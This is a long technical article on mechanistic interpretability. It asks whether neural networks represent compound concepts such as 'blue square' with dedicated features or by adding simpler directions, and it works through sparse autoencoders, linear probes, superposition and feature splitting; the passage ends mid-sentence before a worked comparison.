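# Dedicated features versus on-the-fly composition for complex concepts in neural networks

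## Features, directions and sparse dictionaries

A basic task of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, is to find out how a network represents concepts. Some concepts, such as a colour, are simple, while others combine simpler ones. When a language model processes the phrase "blue square", its internal state has to carry the information that something is blue and that something is square. The network may represent only these two pieces of information, or training may also have given it a separate representation of blue squares. The same question arises for "starts with S", irony and many other concepts that researchers look for inside models. It is hard to answer, partly because the most widely used tool for listing a network's concepts can list "blue square" separately whether or not the network has a separate representation of it.

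### Activations and directions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it, so the vector at any depth is the initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as the shared channel through which parts of the model exchange information. A model's activations at a given point are the numbers it computes there for a given input.

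Since the layers communicate by adding vectors, a natural guess is that concepts are vectors too. The linear representation hypothesis makes this guess precise. It holds that each feature, meaning a property of the input that the network itself represents, has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

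f(x) ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ(x) aᵢ

Here x is the input, f(x) is the activation vector, aᵢ is the direction of feature i, and zᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i, which is zero for most features on most inputs. The idea grew out of the older observation that the word vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the hypothesis its present form in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper largely from the AI company Anthropic. The term then spread quickly, and Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 447 new papers using it in 2025.

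For the blue square, the sum contains a term for blue and a term for square, but the hypothesis does not determine whether it also contains a third term for the combination. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis as a plain sum of concept vectors. This fits the side-by-side reading well, but the list of concepts could also include "blue square". Elhage and colleagues point out that features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input, and that only the step from features to activations is linear. The hypothesis therefore allows a feature that switches on only when blue and square occur together.

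The hypothesis also has exceptions. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples to its strong version, which holds that every feature is a direction rather than just some. Among them are days of the week and months of the year, which several models represent in a circle. They also show that the choice of feature matters a great deal. In one well-known case, researchers applied linear probes (linear classifiers fitted to activations to predict a label) to a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%.

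A successful linear probe shows that information can be read out linearly, but not that the network has a direction for it. Suppose a network has two dimensions and represents blue as (1, 0) and square as (0, 1), so that a blue square is (1, 1). A probe that adds the two coordinates and answers "yes" above 1.5 identifies blue squares perfectly, even though the network has no separate direction for the combination. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the general point that linear separability does not guarantee a consistent direction for a concept.

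### More features than dimensions

In many layers, each coordinate of the activation vector is the output of one neuron. Neurons that match a single clean feature seem to be rare in large language models, so it mostly doesn't work to find a neuron for blue and another for square, then check whether there is one for blue squares. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

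The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. Two features share a single number, h, which equals the first minus the second. When only the first is on, h is 1, and when only the second is on, h is −1, so a simple nonlinear readout can recover both. This fails only when both are on, because h is then 0, the same as when neither is. If each feature is on independently for one input in a hundred, both are on for one in ten thousand. Three features can similarly share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were on most of the time, the networks kept the two most important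 and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks represented more of them, with some interference.

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, so lack of room is a weak argument against a separate "blue square" direction. But combining concepts means that two features are on together, which is when interference causes problems. If blue and square shared a single number in the way just described, the representation of a blue square would disappear.

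Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. Neurons that respond to several features do not prove it, and Shi and colleagues explain why. If two features lie along two neuron axes, rotating them by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the two directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. In the residual stream, the coordinate axes have no special status. Single neurons therefore cannot show whether a network has a dedicated feature for blue squares. A neuron that responds to blue squares may be responding partly to two separate directions, and a network without such a neuron could still have a "blue square" direction spread over hundreds of neurons.

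### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the directions do not line up with neurons, researchers need a method to find them. Bricken and colleagues used sparse dictionary learning, a technique with roots in the neuroscience and signal processing of the 1990s. They implemented it with a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They collected 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons and trained SAEs to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few learned directions. The learned units of an SAE are called latents, and the number of latents is its dictionary size, which ranged from 512 to 131,072 in these experiments.

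The encoder comes first. It takes an activation f(x) and computes one number for each latent j:

cⱼ(x) = max(0, wⱼ · f(x) + bⱼ)

where the weights wⱼ and the bias bⱼ are learned. The latent fires when this number is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the decoder directions dⱼ of the latents that fired, each scaled by its number, plus a constant vector:

f̂(x) = b₀ + Σⱼ cⱼ(x) dⱼ

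Training adjusts all these weights to make a two-part loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖² + λ Σⱼ cⱼ(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error. It is not enough alone, because with more latents than dimensions there are infinitely many ways to write the same activation as a sum. The second term is the sparsity term, which favours sums with few active latents, and λ sets its weight.

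Ideally, training would penalise the number of active latents, called L0. But this count does not change when a weight changes by a tiny amount, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The original method instead penalises the sum of the latents' values, the L1 norm. An SAE could lower this penalty by making every value small and every decoder direction long to compensate, so the directions usually have a fixed length of 1. Even then, the penalty pushes the values of active latents below what the best reconstruction would require. A later design, TopK, drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest latent values on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the user sets the sparsity directly. Barez and colleagues report common values of k between 32 and 150.

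An SAE's encoder is deliberately simple. Classical dictionary learning searches for the best sparse sum separately for each input, whereas an SAE computes one in a single pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that this sum may not be the best one. Bricken and colleagues accepted this partly for speed. They also worried that a stronger search might recover features that the model itself cannot read from its activations.

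The two-dimensional network from before shows how the parts interact. Blue is (1, 0), square is (0, 1), a blue square is (1, 1), and λ is 0.1. An SAE with two latents can give them exactly those two directions. On a blue square both fire with value 1, the reconstruction is perfect, and the loss is 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2. (Training would in fact settle on values of 0.95, with an error of 0.005 and a penalty of 0.19. This is the downward pull just described.)

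Suppose the dictionary also has a third latent whose direction is (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the other two. If it fires alone with value 1.41, it also rebuilds (1, 1) perfectly, and the loss falls to about 0.14. The encoder can produce this activation by giving the new latent weights (1.41, 1.41) and a bias of −1.41, so that it fires on blue squares but not on things that are only blue or only square. With weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), the two original latents each fire when only their own property is present and stay silent on blue squares. The loss is unchanged on inputs with just one of the two properties, so the three-latent dictionary has the lower loss overall.

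TopK can also favour a dedicated "blue square" latent. With k = 2, both dictionaries reconstruct the blue square exactly. With k = 1, the two-latent dictionary has to drop either the colour or the shape, so only the dictionary with a "blue square" latent reconstructs it exactly.

### Latents are not features

By construction, the network in this example has no feature for "blue square" beyond those for "blue" and "square". The SAE learned a "blue square" latent anyway, because one active latent is sparser than two. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same effect with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent all nine combinations with six latents, two of which fire on each input. A larger SAE can have one latent per combination, so that only one of its nine latents fires on each input.

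What follows therefore depends heavily on the distinction between latents and features. A latent is a unit of the tool, and a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The early papers used "feature" for both, and many still do, which makes it easy to infer "the model has a feature for blue squares" from "the SAE has a latent for blue squares". Some latents may well match features, but researchers have to establish this for each one, which is why Shi and colleagues keep the two words separate.

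Before training an SAE, the user has to choose the dictionary size and L0, the latter either directly through k or indirectly through λ. The network determines neither. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, with dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304. The average L0 stayed between about 35 and 44, while the reconstruction error fell at every step, from 2.72 for the smallest dictionary to 1.14 for the largest. The gains shrank but did not stop at any size tested, so a researcher could not tell from the error alone when the dictionary had one latent per feature. A much larger dictionary, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, has 34 million latents. Shi and colleagues report that roughly 12 million of them ever fire. These figures do not estimate how many features a model has. As a dictionary grows, broad latents also tend to give way to narrower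 ones (feature splitting), and a general latent can fail to fire where a more specific one has taken over (feature absorption), as the "blue" latent did above.

### What a latent stands for

Training doesn't label latents, so researchers usually interpret a latent by first looking for what its top-activating examples, the passages on which it fires most strongly, have in common. Bricken and colleagues studied one latent whose top examples were in Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. In the examples they checked, the latent did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but another Arabic-script latent fired in exactly those places.

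Top-activating examples can mislead. A survey by Shi and colleagues describes a 2021 experiment on BERT, an earlier language model, in which annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences that scored highest along a given direction. They found a pattern in 80% of cases for the model's own coordinates, 82% for random directions, and 14% for randomly chosen sentences. The survey also cites SAEs that scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

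Stronger evidence comes from changing the activations and observing the output. In an ablation, the researcher removes a latent's contribution and then runs the rest of the model. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. In steering, the researcher holds a latent at a high value or adds its direction to the activations. The same team gave the model a list of the numbers from one to ten, held the Arabic latent at its highest observed value, and used the resulting text to check their interpretation of it as an Arabic-script latent. The best-known case is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Lee and colleagues describe how increasing its value steered the model's text towards the bridge.

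Interventions of this kind show that a direction affects the model's behaviour, but they don't show whether a compound concept has its own dedicated feature. The two-dimensional network has no dedicated "blue square" feature, yet ablating the "blue square" latent removes all of (1, 1), both colour and shape, and steering with it strengthens both. The output would change as one would expect if the network did have such a feature.

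## What it means for a concept to be dedicated or composed

Comparing a network's activations on four kinds of input helps define a dedicated "blue square" feature exactly: things that are neither blue nor square, only blue, only square, or both. The results can vary by layer and dataset. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies a model, a location in that model, a definition of the feature and a dataset. The same holds for claims about combinations.

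### Three formats for a combination

Let v_A and v_B be the directions of two concepts, A and B. Under additive composition, the network represents "A and B" as v_A + v_B, and nothing else in the activation depends on the combination. A dedicated feature is another direction, v_AB, that is present only when A and B both hold. It may replace v_A and v_B, or it may be added to them, as in the mixed format, where the network represents "A and B" as v_A + v_B + v_AB.

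In three dimensions, with one axis for blue, one for square and one for the combination, the formats look like this:

| Input | Additive | Dedicated feature alone | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Only blue | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Only square | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Blue square | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

Real activations will rarely match a column exactly. If blue squares gave (1, 1, 0.1), the format would be mixed, but the additive part would make up nearly all of the activation. Measuring the size of the third coordinate is therefore often more useful than checking whether it is zero. Researchers subtract the average contribution of each simpler concept and call the remainder the interaction component.

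A leftover can also appear without a dedicated feature. If blue squares gave (0.8, 0.8, 0), the plain sum would be wrong only because the network had weakened both parts, and there would still be no extra direction for the combination. The extra direction should also be roughly the same for large blue squares, small ones and blue squares in unusual sentences; otherwise it is a side effect of context.

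### Activations and weights

These formats describe activations. Whether the weights contain a mechanism specific to the combination is a separate question, though the two are easy to confuse.

Suppose a neuron reads the first two coordinates and computes max(0, blue + square − 1). Its output is 1 for a blue square and 0 for the other three kinds of input. If the layer writes this output along the third axis, the network has a dedicated feature in its activations and a specific mechanism in its weights. The network still has to compute the feature for every input, because training stores only the weights. Additive composition also needs stored weights, such as those that turn the token "blue" into the blue direction. Dedicated features and composition therefore can't be distinguished by calling one stored and the other computed.

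A model can have weights specific to a combination of features without having a separate direction for that combination. The philosophy paper *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) considers the idea that a model represents "king" through features such as masculine, royal, leader and head of family. If so, the activation is just the sum of those features. But the model also stores a vector for the token "king", so it has weights specific to this combination.

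A concept can also have its own direction without having any weights specific to it. For example, a layer that multiplies every colour coordinate by every shape coordinate has a separate output for blue squares and for every other colour-shape pair, including pairs that never occurred in training.

Directions and mechanisms also differ in how much network width they require. Shi and colleagues report that, for certain families of sparse true-or-false tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the results. A network therefore needs both room for a "blue square" direction and a way to compute when that direction applies. Their survey also covers constructions in which many such computations share neurons, so a mechanism for blue squares need not be a single neuron.

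### What a linear probe can settle

A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the coordinates with a threshold. In the earlier two-dimensional example, weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 pick out blue squares in the additive format. If the network has a dedicated feature, a probe can use the third coordinate instead. A perfect probe for "blue square" is therefore compatible with all three formats.

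Probes for the parts have the same weakness. When the dedicated feature is active without the features for its parts, a probe with weights (1, 0, 1) and a threshold of 0.5 picks out everything blue, even though the activation for a blue square doesn't contain the blue direction. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note on composition and superposition, makes this point about red. If a layer has one neuron for each colour-shape pair, a linear probe can predict "red", but Olah thinks it would be wrong to say the layer has a red feature.

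The choice of negative examples also matters. If most are neither blue nor square, a probe that detects only blue will score well. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem for a probe meant to detect politicians. If the negative examples are random tokens, very few of them refer to people, so the probe may detect people in general.

A more informative target is "exactly one of the two", also called exclusive or (XOR). It is true of blue circles and red squares but false of blue squares. No linear probe can read it from a plain sum. To see why, let the probe have weight p on blue, weight q on square and threshold t:

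- On inputs with neither property the total is 0 and the answer should be no, so t must be at least 0.
- On inputs with exactly one property the answer should be yes, so p and q must each be greater than t.
- On blue squares the total is p + q, which is then greater than 2t and therefore greater than t, so the probe wrongly outputs yes.

If the four kinds of input are equally common, the best achievable accuracy is 75%, which a probe for "at least one of the two" reaches. In the mixed format, a probe can classify every input correctly, because weights of (1, 1, −2) give totals of 0, 1, 1 and 0, which a threshold of 0.5 separates.

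An XOR probe that clearly beats 75% is therefore evidence against a purely additive format, but it doesn't establish a dedicated feature. If blue squares gave (0.4, 0.4, 0), the first two coordinates would sum to 0.8, compared with 1 for inputs with only one of the properties. A threshold of 0.9 on that sum would then classify XOR correctly without a third direction.

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024) applied this kind of test to Meta's language model LLaMA-2-13B. The inputs were statements about the locations of cities, half of them negated, each preceded by "Alice:" or "Bob:". The two features were whether the input began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". Linear probes detected the XOR of these features almost perfectly, although Marks could see no use for it in the model. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, their accuracy was no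 higher than 75%.

It is unclear how general this is. One commenter on the post described a similar test on another model, where probes scored above 90% on the individual features but at most 75% on their XOR. Another suggested that the XOR signal is a side effect rather than something the model computes. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, may help to write both features. A head that carries both at once may contribute less to each, so the representation of one feature shifts slightly whenever the other is present. A probe can use this shift if it is systematic. The activation would then be non-additive, but no weights would be dedicated to the combination.

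Such a signal can also be weak. *Compressed Computation* (2025) analyses a toy network for computing the AND of pairs of inputs. A linear readout could recover both a single input and the XOR of two inputs, but the XOR readout needed weights of up to 13.3, compared with 4 for the single input. Large weights mean the readout is amplifying small differences.

Even an untrained network can make a lot of information linearly readable. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two numbers through a fixed random transformation and then through a small network. With about 100 units, a linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly whether or not the network had been trained. Trained and untrained networks differed in how much of the variation in their activations the two numbers explained linearly. The share was about 20% for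 wide untrained networks. At a width of 1,024, it was 78% after ordinary training and 99% after training with a strong penalty on large weights.

This experiment tested simple quantities, but the argument extends to combinations, because almost any smooth function of a random network's inputs can be read linearly from its activations if the network is wide enough. Marks's shuffled control is evidence against this explanation for LLaMA-2-13B. Predicting activations from concepts tests format better than predicting concepts from activations, because it measures how much of the activation the component concepts leave unexplained.

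### Thorpe's coloured shapes

The distinction between dedicated and composed representations predates language models. In 1989, Thorpe devised four codes for coloured shapes to illustrate possibilities in neuroscience, and Olah discusses them. Suppose there are four colours and four shapes, making 16 combinations, and each neuron is either on or off.

The local code uses the "dedicated feature alone" format for every combination. It has 16 neurons, one per combination, and only one is on at a time. The semi-local code uses additive composition. It has eight neurons, four for the colours and four for the shapes, and two are on at a time. The highly distributed code needs only four neurons, because four on-off neurons have 16 possible patterns, one for each combination.

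Olah argues that the codes, which have one, two or as many as four neurons active at once, differ in two separate respects: whether they use composition and whether they use superposition. The semi-local code saves neurons through composition, since blue squares and blue circles share the blue neuron. The highly distributed code saves neurons through superposition and does not use composition, because its features are whole combinations, as in the local code. The number of active neurons therefore does not show whether a network composes. The remaining code, which Thorpe called semi-distributed, uses both. It composes colours with shapes, and the colours share neurons among themselves. For example, neurons A and B are on together for green, and D and E for square.

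Olah's main claim is that composition and superposition compete. With m on-off neurons, a network can represent only m features that combine freely, but about 2^m items if no two of them ever occur together. The competition eases when features are rare, because most combinations then hardly ever occur and the network can use their patterns for other features. This allows the mixed format, in which a network composes colours with shapes and also has dedicated features for a few combinations. Olah warns that the note is informal and may contain mistakes, and its examples are hand-built codes rather than measurements of trained networks.

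### The case for composition

The best-known argument for composition is about numbers. Take ten attributes, such as colour, shape and size, with ten possible values each. Composition needs 10 × 10 = 100 directions, one for each value. A dedicated feature for every full description would take 10^10, or ten billion. The argument has three premises:

1. A network has to be able to represent any of these descriptions.
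2. Without composition, it needs a separate feature for each one.
3. No network can have that many features.

It follows that the network composes.

The third premise is weak as an argument about storage. Thorpe's densest code would need only 34 neurons, because 34 on-off neurons have about 17 billion patterns. The real difficulty is using and learning such a code. Olah points out that a linear readout cannot pick out most colours or shapes from it, so a later layer that needed only the colour would first have to decode the whole pattern. Training would also have to cover ten billion cases separately, most of which would never appear in the data. The argument is much stronger if it rests on these difficulties instead of the storage limit.

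The counting argument makes it very likely that networks compose long descriptions, but it doesn't show whether they compose "blue square". A network needs some way to represent rare descriptions, but it may also have dedicated features for common ones. The huge number of combinations comes from combining all ten attributes at once. There are 45 pairs of attributes with 100 combinations of values each, so there are only 4,500 descriptions like "blue square", and a large network could plausibly have a dedicated feature for every one of them.

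A second argument for composition is that networks generalise. A network can describe a lilac hexagon even if no lilac hexagon appeared in its training data. It could not have learned a dedicated feature without examples, so it must be combining its features for lilac and hexagon. Composition is also useful to later layers because weights that respond to the lilac direction work for every lilac shape, including new ones.

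One weakness is the assumption that a network can learn a direction for a combination only from examples of that combination. But the multiplying layer described above gives every pair its own direction, including new pairs. Generalisation is therefore evidence against mechanisms specific to each pair, but not against separate directions. Networks also do not always generalise this way. Kutluozen and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained vision models often failed on new combinations, even within a single domain.

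### The case for dedicated features

Some combinations are so frequent that a network benefits from learning them separately. Gurnee and colleagues looked for compound words in the Pythia models, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers they found neurons that each responded to many unrelated sequences of tokens. Several such neurons together represented "social security". Word sequences have to share neurons because there are far more possible sequences than neurons in the model.

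An extra direction helps a language model predict text only if the combination predicts something that its parts do not, so the argument supports dedicated features for combinations that are both frequent and informative. "Social security" is a good candidate because words like "benefits" and "number" often follow it, and neither "social" nor "security" alone makes them especially likely. "Blue square" may be just as common in some texts but predict nothing beyond what "blue" and "square" already do.

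Idioms are the extreme case of unpredictable meaning. To "kick the bucket" is to die, but adding a direction for kicking to a direction for buckets doesn't produce one for dying. If later layers use the idiom's meaning, some part of the network must recognise the whole phrase. The network could then add its existing direction for dying, which it also uses for "pass away" and "perish". The weights would contain a mechanism specific to the idiom, but the activation would be a sum of the simpler directions for kick, bucket and die. Unpredictable meaning is therefore strong evidence for a specific mechanism but much weaker evidence for a dedicated feature.

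A subtler case from the theory of concepts is the guppy, which is an excellent example of a pet fish but not a typical pet or a typical fish. This is a problem for theories in which the typical cases of a combination follow from the typical cases of its parts. Suppose a network scores how well an animal fits "pet fish" by adding its fit to "pet" and its fit to "fish", as a linear comparison with the plain sum would. With made-up scores, a guppy might come last with 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, behind a dog with 1 + 0 = 1 and a trout with 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.

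A dedicated feature for pet fish could fix this, but so could a nonlinear step. If a later layer took the smaller of the two scores, the guppy would get 0.3, the trout 0.1 and the dog 0. That order is right, but 0.3 is a low score for one of the best examples of a pet fish. People also know that pet fish tend to be small, colourful and kept in tanks, which goes beyond what they know about pets or fish in general. The network would have to learn these facts about the combination, but as with the idiom, it could represent them by adding existing directions for "small", "colourful" and "tank".

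The last argument is that later layers sometimes need distinctions that a sum cannot provide. Olah gives the example of a neuron that should respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. A linear readout can do this if each combination has its own neuron, but not if the combinations are composed by adding colour and shape vectors. The vectors for a black circle and a white triangle add up to black + white + circle + triangle, and so do the vectors for a black triangle and a white circle. A linear readout therefore gives both pairs the same total score, so it cannot put both members of one pair above a threshold and both members of the other below it.

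This argument for dedicated features is strong only for linear networks. Transformers have nonlinear neurons in every layer, and such a neuron can compute "black and circle" from the plain sum where the network uses it. The network has to compute the distinction somewhere, but earlier activations need not already contain a direction for black circles.

### Which part goes with which

A plain sum also doesn't record how its parts are related. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, imagine a duck perched on a capybara. Adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same result whichever animal is on top. Two coloured shapes have the same problem, because a red circle with a blue square has the same sum as a red square with a blue circle. Dedicated features would solve this, since "red circle" + "blue square" is a different sum from "red square" +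 "blue circle". Wattenberg and Viégas survey other solutions, so the options are not limited to plain sums and a separately learned feature for every pair.

One is matrix binding. To represent the ordered pair (x, y), the network computes

r = Ax + By

where A and B are two fixed matrices. The matrices turn the duck vector into one direction when the duck is on top and another when it is underneath. Attention layers do something similar when they add information about one token to the residual stream of another, although Wattenberg and Viégas note that the analogy is not exact.

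If a network works this way, an SAE is likely to learn two latents for each concept, one for the original direction and one for its transformed copy. The paper calls such duplicates echo features. A researcher might mistake "duck on top" for a separately learned concept when it is the output of a rule that applies to every animal.

Another solution is for the network to give two related tokens matching identifiers. It can then link "blue" to "square" because parts of their activations are similar. The identifiers themselves may be almost arbitrary and change from text to text, so neither activation needs a fixed direction for "blue square". Because the information is in the match between the two activations, an SAE applied to one activation at a time could miss it.

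The outer product comes closest to erasing the line between composed and dedicated representations. It multiplies every coordinate of x by every coordinate of y and arranges the results in a grid:

r = x yᵀ

Let blue be (1, 0) and red (0, 1), and let square be (1, 0) and circle (0, 1). A blue square then has a 1 in the top-left cell and zeros elsewhere, and each of the other three pairs has its own cell. This is Thorpe's local code for two colours and two shapes. The activations look as if the network learned four separate features, but a single rule produced them all.

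A grid made from two vectors of length n has n² cells, so practical schemes compress it back to n numbers. There are still as many candidate directions as pairs, which means a million if x and y each draw on the same 1,000 features.

This affects what SAEs can find. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture". Texts might mention "inspiring" and "architecture" often enough for an SAE to learn a latent for each, but mention the combination too rarely for it to get its own. The combination's direction would exist in the network but remain part of what they call dark matter, so the absence of a latent for a combination is also weak evidence about how the network represents it.

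They see a possible sign of such a scheme in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained. It had no general latent for English prepositions, but had one for prepositions in scientific or statistical contexts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. A product of "preposition" and "topic" would give this pattern. The SAE's bias towards sparse codes would also give it, just as that bias favoured a "blue square" latent in a network with no such feature.

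Wattenberg and Viégas present their arguments as conjectures, and the evidence they cite on outer products and related schemes is mixed. A study of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, found little sign of these schemes, but there are some indications that recurrent networks, an older type of language model, learn something similar.

### Parts of an activation and parts of a meaning

Successful reconstruction from SAE latents proves very little on its own about meaning. If an SAE rebuilds the activation for "blue square" from one latent for blue and one for square, Grindrod argues, it doesn't follow that the phrase's meaning, as the model represents it, consists of those two parts. In Grindrod's analogy, every English word is printed on its own sheet of paper and each sheet is cut into ten columns. Many strips will be identical, so the same strip can help rebuild many different words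 even though it carries no information about what they mean. Grindrod accepts that SAE latents are more promising than strips of paper, because people can often interpret them.

The argument is part of an older dispute in the philosophy of language. Decompositionalists think word meanings are built from a stock of basic meanings, as "bachelor" might be built from "unmarried" and "man". Atomists think each word has its meaning independently of all others, while holists think words get their meanings from their relations to one another. Language models seem to fit holism, since they place words with similar meanings close together, but the discovery of interpretable latents appeared to favour decomposition.

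Grindrod examined which latents in Bricken and colleagues' dictionary contributed to the word "growing" in a sentence from the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*. The four that stood out were for forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", apparently first-person contexts, and verbs to do with the body. The latent for "grow" carried most of the meaning, so the dictionary had hardly split the word's meaning into parts. A random sample from a larger model included latents for salt, roofing materials and air conditioning systems, which are hardly basic units of meaning. Grindrod concludes that latents are better seen as meaningful units on a par with words, and that holism can accommodate them.

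This is a reasonable objection to treating latents as basic meanings, but it doesn't apply to additive composition. A network can represent "blue square" as v_blue + v_square even if "blue" is not a basic unit of meaning in any philosophical sense. The claim is only that these two directions explain the activation, with nothing further added by their combination.

Grindrod also writes that we should not expect a meaningful feature halfway between the salt latent and the air conditioning latent. Under additive composition, however, an activation in which both are equally strong points in that halfway direction. If the two often occurred together, an SAE could learn an interpretable latent for that direction, like the "blue square" latent in the two-dimensional example.

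One problem from the dispute, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the residuum problem, does carry over to activations. Everything red is coloured, so a decompositional account might say that "red" means "coloured" plus something else. But it is hard to say what that something else could be, since nothing can have it without also being coloured.

Suppose a network's activations are (1, 0) for coloured things in general and (1, 1) for red things. The network could be representing red as the coloured direction plus an extra direction, (0, 1), or as a single direction, (1, 1), that replaces the coloured one. Both descriptions predict the same activations. With blue and square, inputs that are square but not blue reveal the square direction by itself. No input can isolate red from coloured in this way, because everything red is coloured.

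The same difficulty arises whenever one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". If blue things produced (1, 0) plus a different extra direction, the first description would be simpler, because red and blue things would share the first coordinate. That is a reason to prefer the first description, but the activations for red things would be the same under either one.

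## Feature splitting: finer concepts or compounds of simpler ones

When a broad latent splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, the narrower latents may match features of the network that the smaller dictionary had to lump together. They may also be compounds that add simpler directions together, like the "blue square" latent in the two-dimensional example.

### Splitting in the original dictionaries

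Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting after comparing dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents for their one-layer model. The smallest had one latent for base64, which encodes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The middle one had three, and the largest had many more. Of the middle dictionary's three latents, one fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the team noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. They decoded the strings on which it fired most strongly and found readable ASCII text inside them. The top examples for the other two latents contained none.

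The narrower latents also affected the model's output differently. A latent in the smallest dictionary fired on "the" in mathematical prose and made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. In the largest of the three, a latent for "the" in machine learning text made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and one for "the" in abstract algebra made "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely. Another of the team's dictionaries had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context.

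Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, saw the same thing in a much larger model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. Latents with similar directions also tended to have related meanings. Latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio were close to the Golden Gate Bridge latent, those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and one for the Isle of Skye was further still. Not every new latent came from a split, since the two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents in this neighbourhood with no counterpart in the smallest.

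### Finer features or sums

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of features that dictionary learning would return if it had unlimited latents. Many of these features would form clusters with similar directions because they have similar effects. For example, features for full stops in different contexts would all predict a space and a capital letter. A small dictionary has too few latents to represent each feature in a cluster separately, so it covers them all with one broad latent, and a larger dictionary separates them.

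They supported this by pointing to latents in their smallest dictionaries that fired on every instance of a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word. Such a feature has no obvious use in the layer they studied, because the model can learn which tokens usually follow "P" without it. The latent makes more sense as a merged version of many features, each for "P" in a particular context, and in larger dictionaries it did split into context-specific latents.

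On the other reading, the network has one direction for "the" and one for machine learning text, and the larger dictionary has a compound latent for their sum. Leask and colleagues found a pattern that fits this reading when they compared latents across dictionary sizes: some latents in a larger dictionary closely resembled several latents in a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues had also noticed that latents merge as well as split, so that the family tree is not really a tree. A latent for "blue square" would look just like this, because its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both blue and square. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

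*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats finer concepts and compounds as separate problems. A punctuation latent may split into finer latents for commas, full stops and question marks, whereas "red triangle" combines two independent properties. Real examples often fit both descriptions. A digit in a base64 string is a kind of base64 token, but it is also a combination of "base64" and "digit", which each occur without the other. Base64 that encodes readable text is a better candidate for a finer concept, since it is hard to identify an independent concept that would combine with "base64" to produce it.

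Finer features would explain the different predictions of the "the" latents, but so would sums of simpler features. Suppose the direction for "the" adds 2 to the score of every noun, and the direction for machine learning text adds 2 to the score of every machine learning term. In a one-layer model, effects on the scores roughly add up, so the sum of the two directions adds 4 to "dataset", but only 2 to an unrelated noun like "banana" or a technical verb like "overfit". A compound latent that combines the two directions would therefore favour the same words as a dedicated feature for "the" in machine learning text.

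### The cost of a blue square

The two-dimensional example showed that one "blue square" latent can lower an SAE's loss. With three colours and three shapes, the calculation also shows how many latents this takes. Suppose the network has six directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and every input has one colour and one shape, each with strength 1. A blue square is then v_blue + v_square, a vector of length √2, or about 1.41. With the same kind of encoder as before and the decoder's constant vector at zero, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

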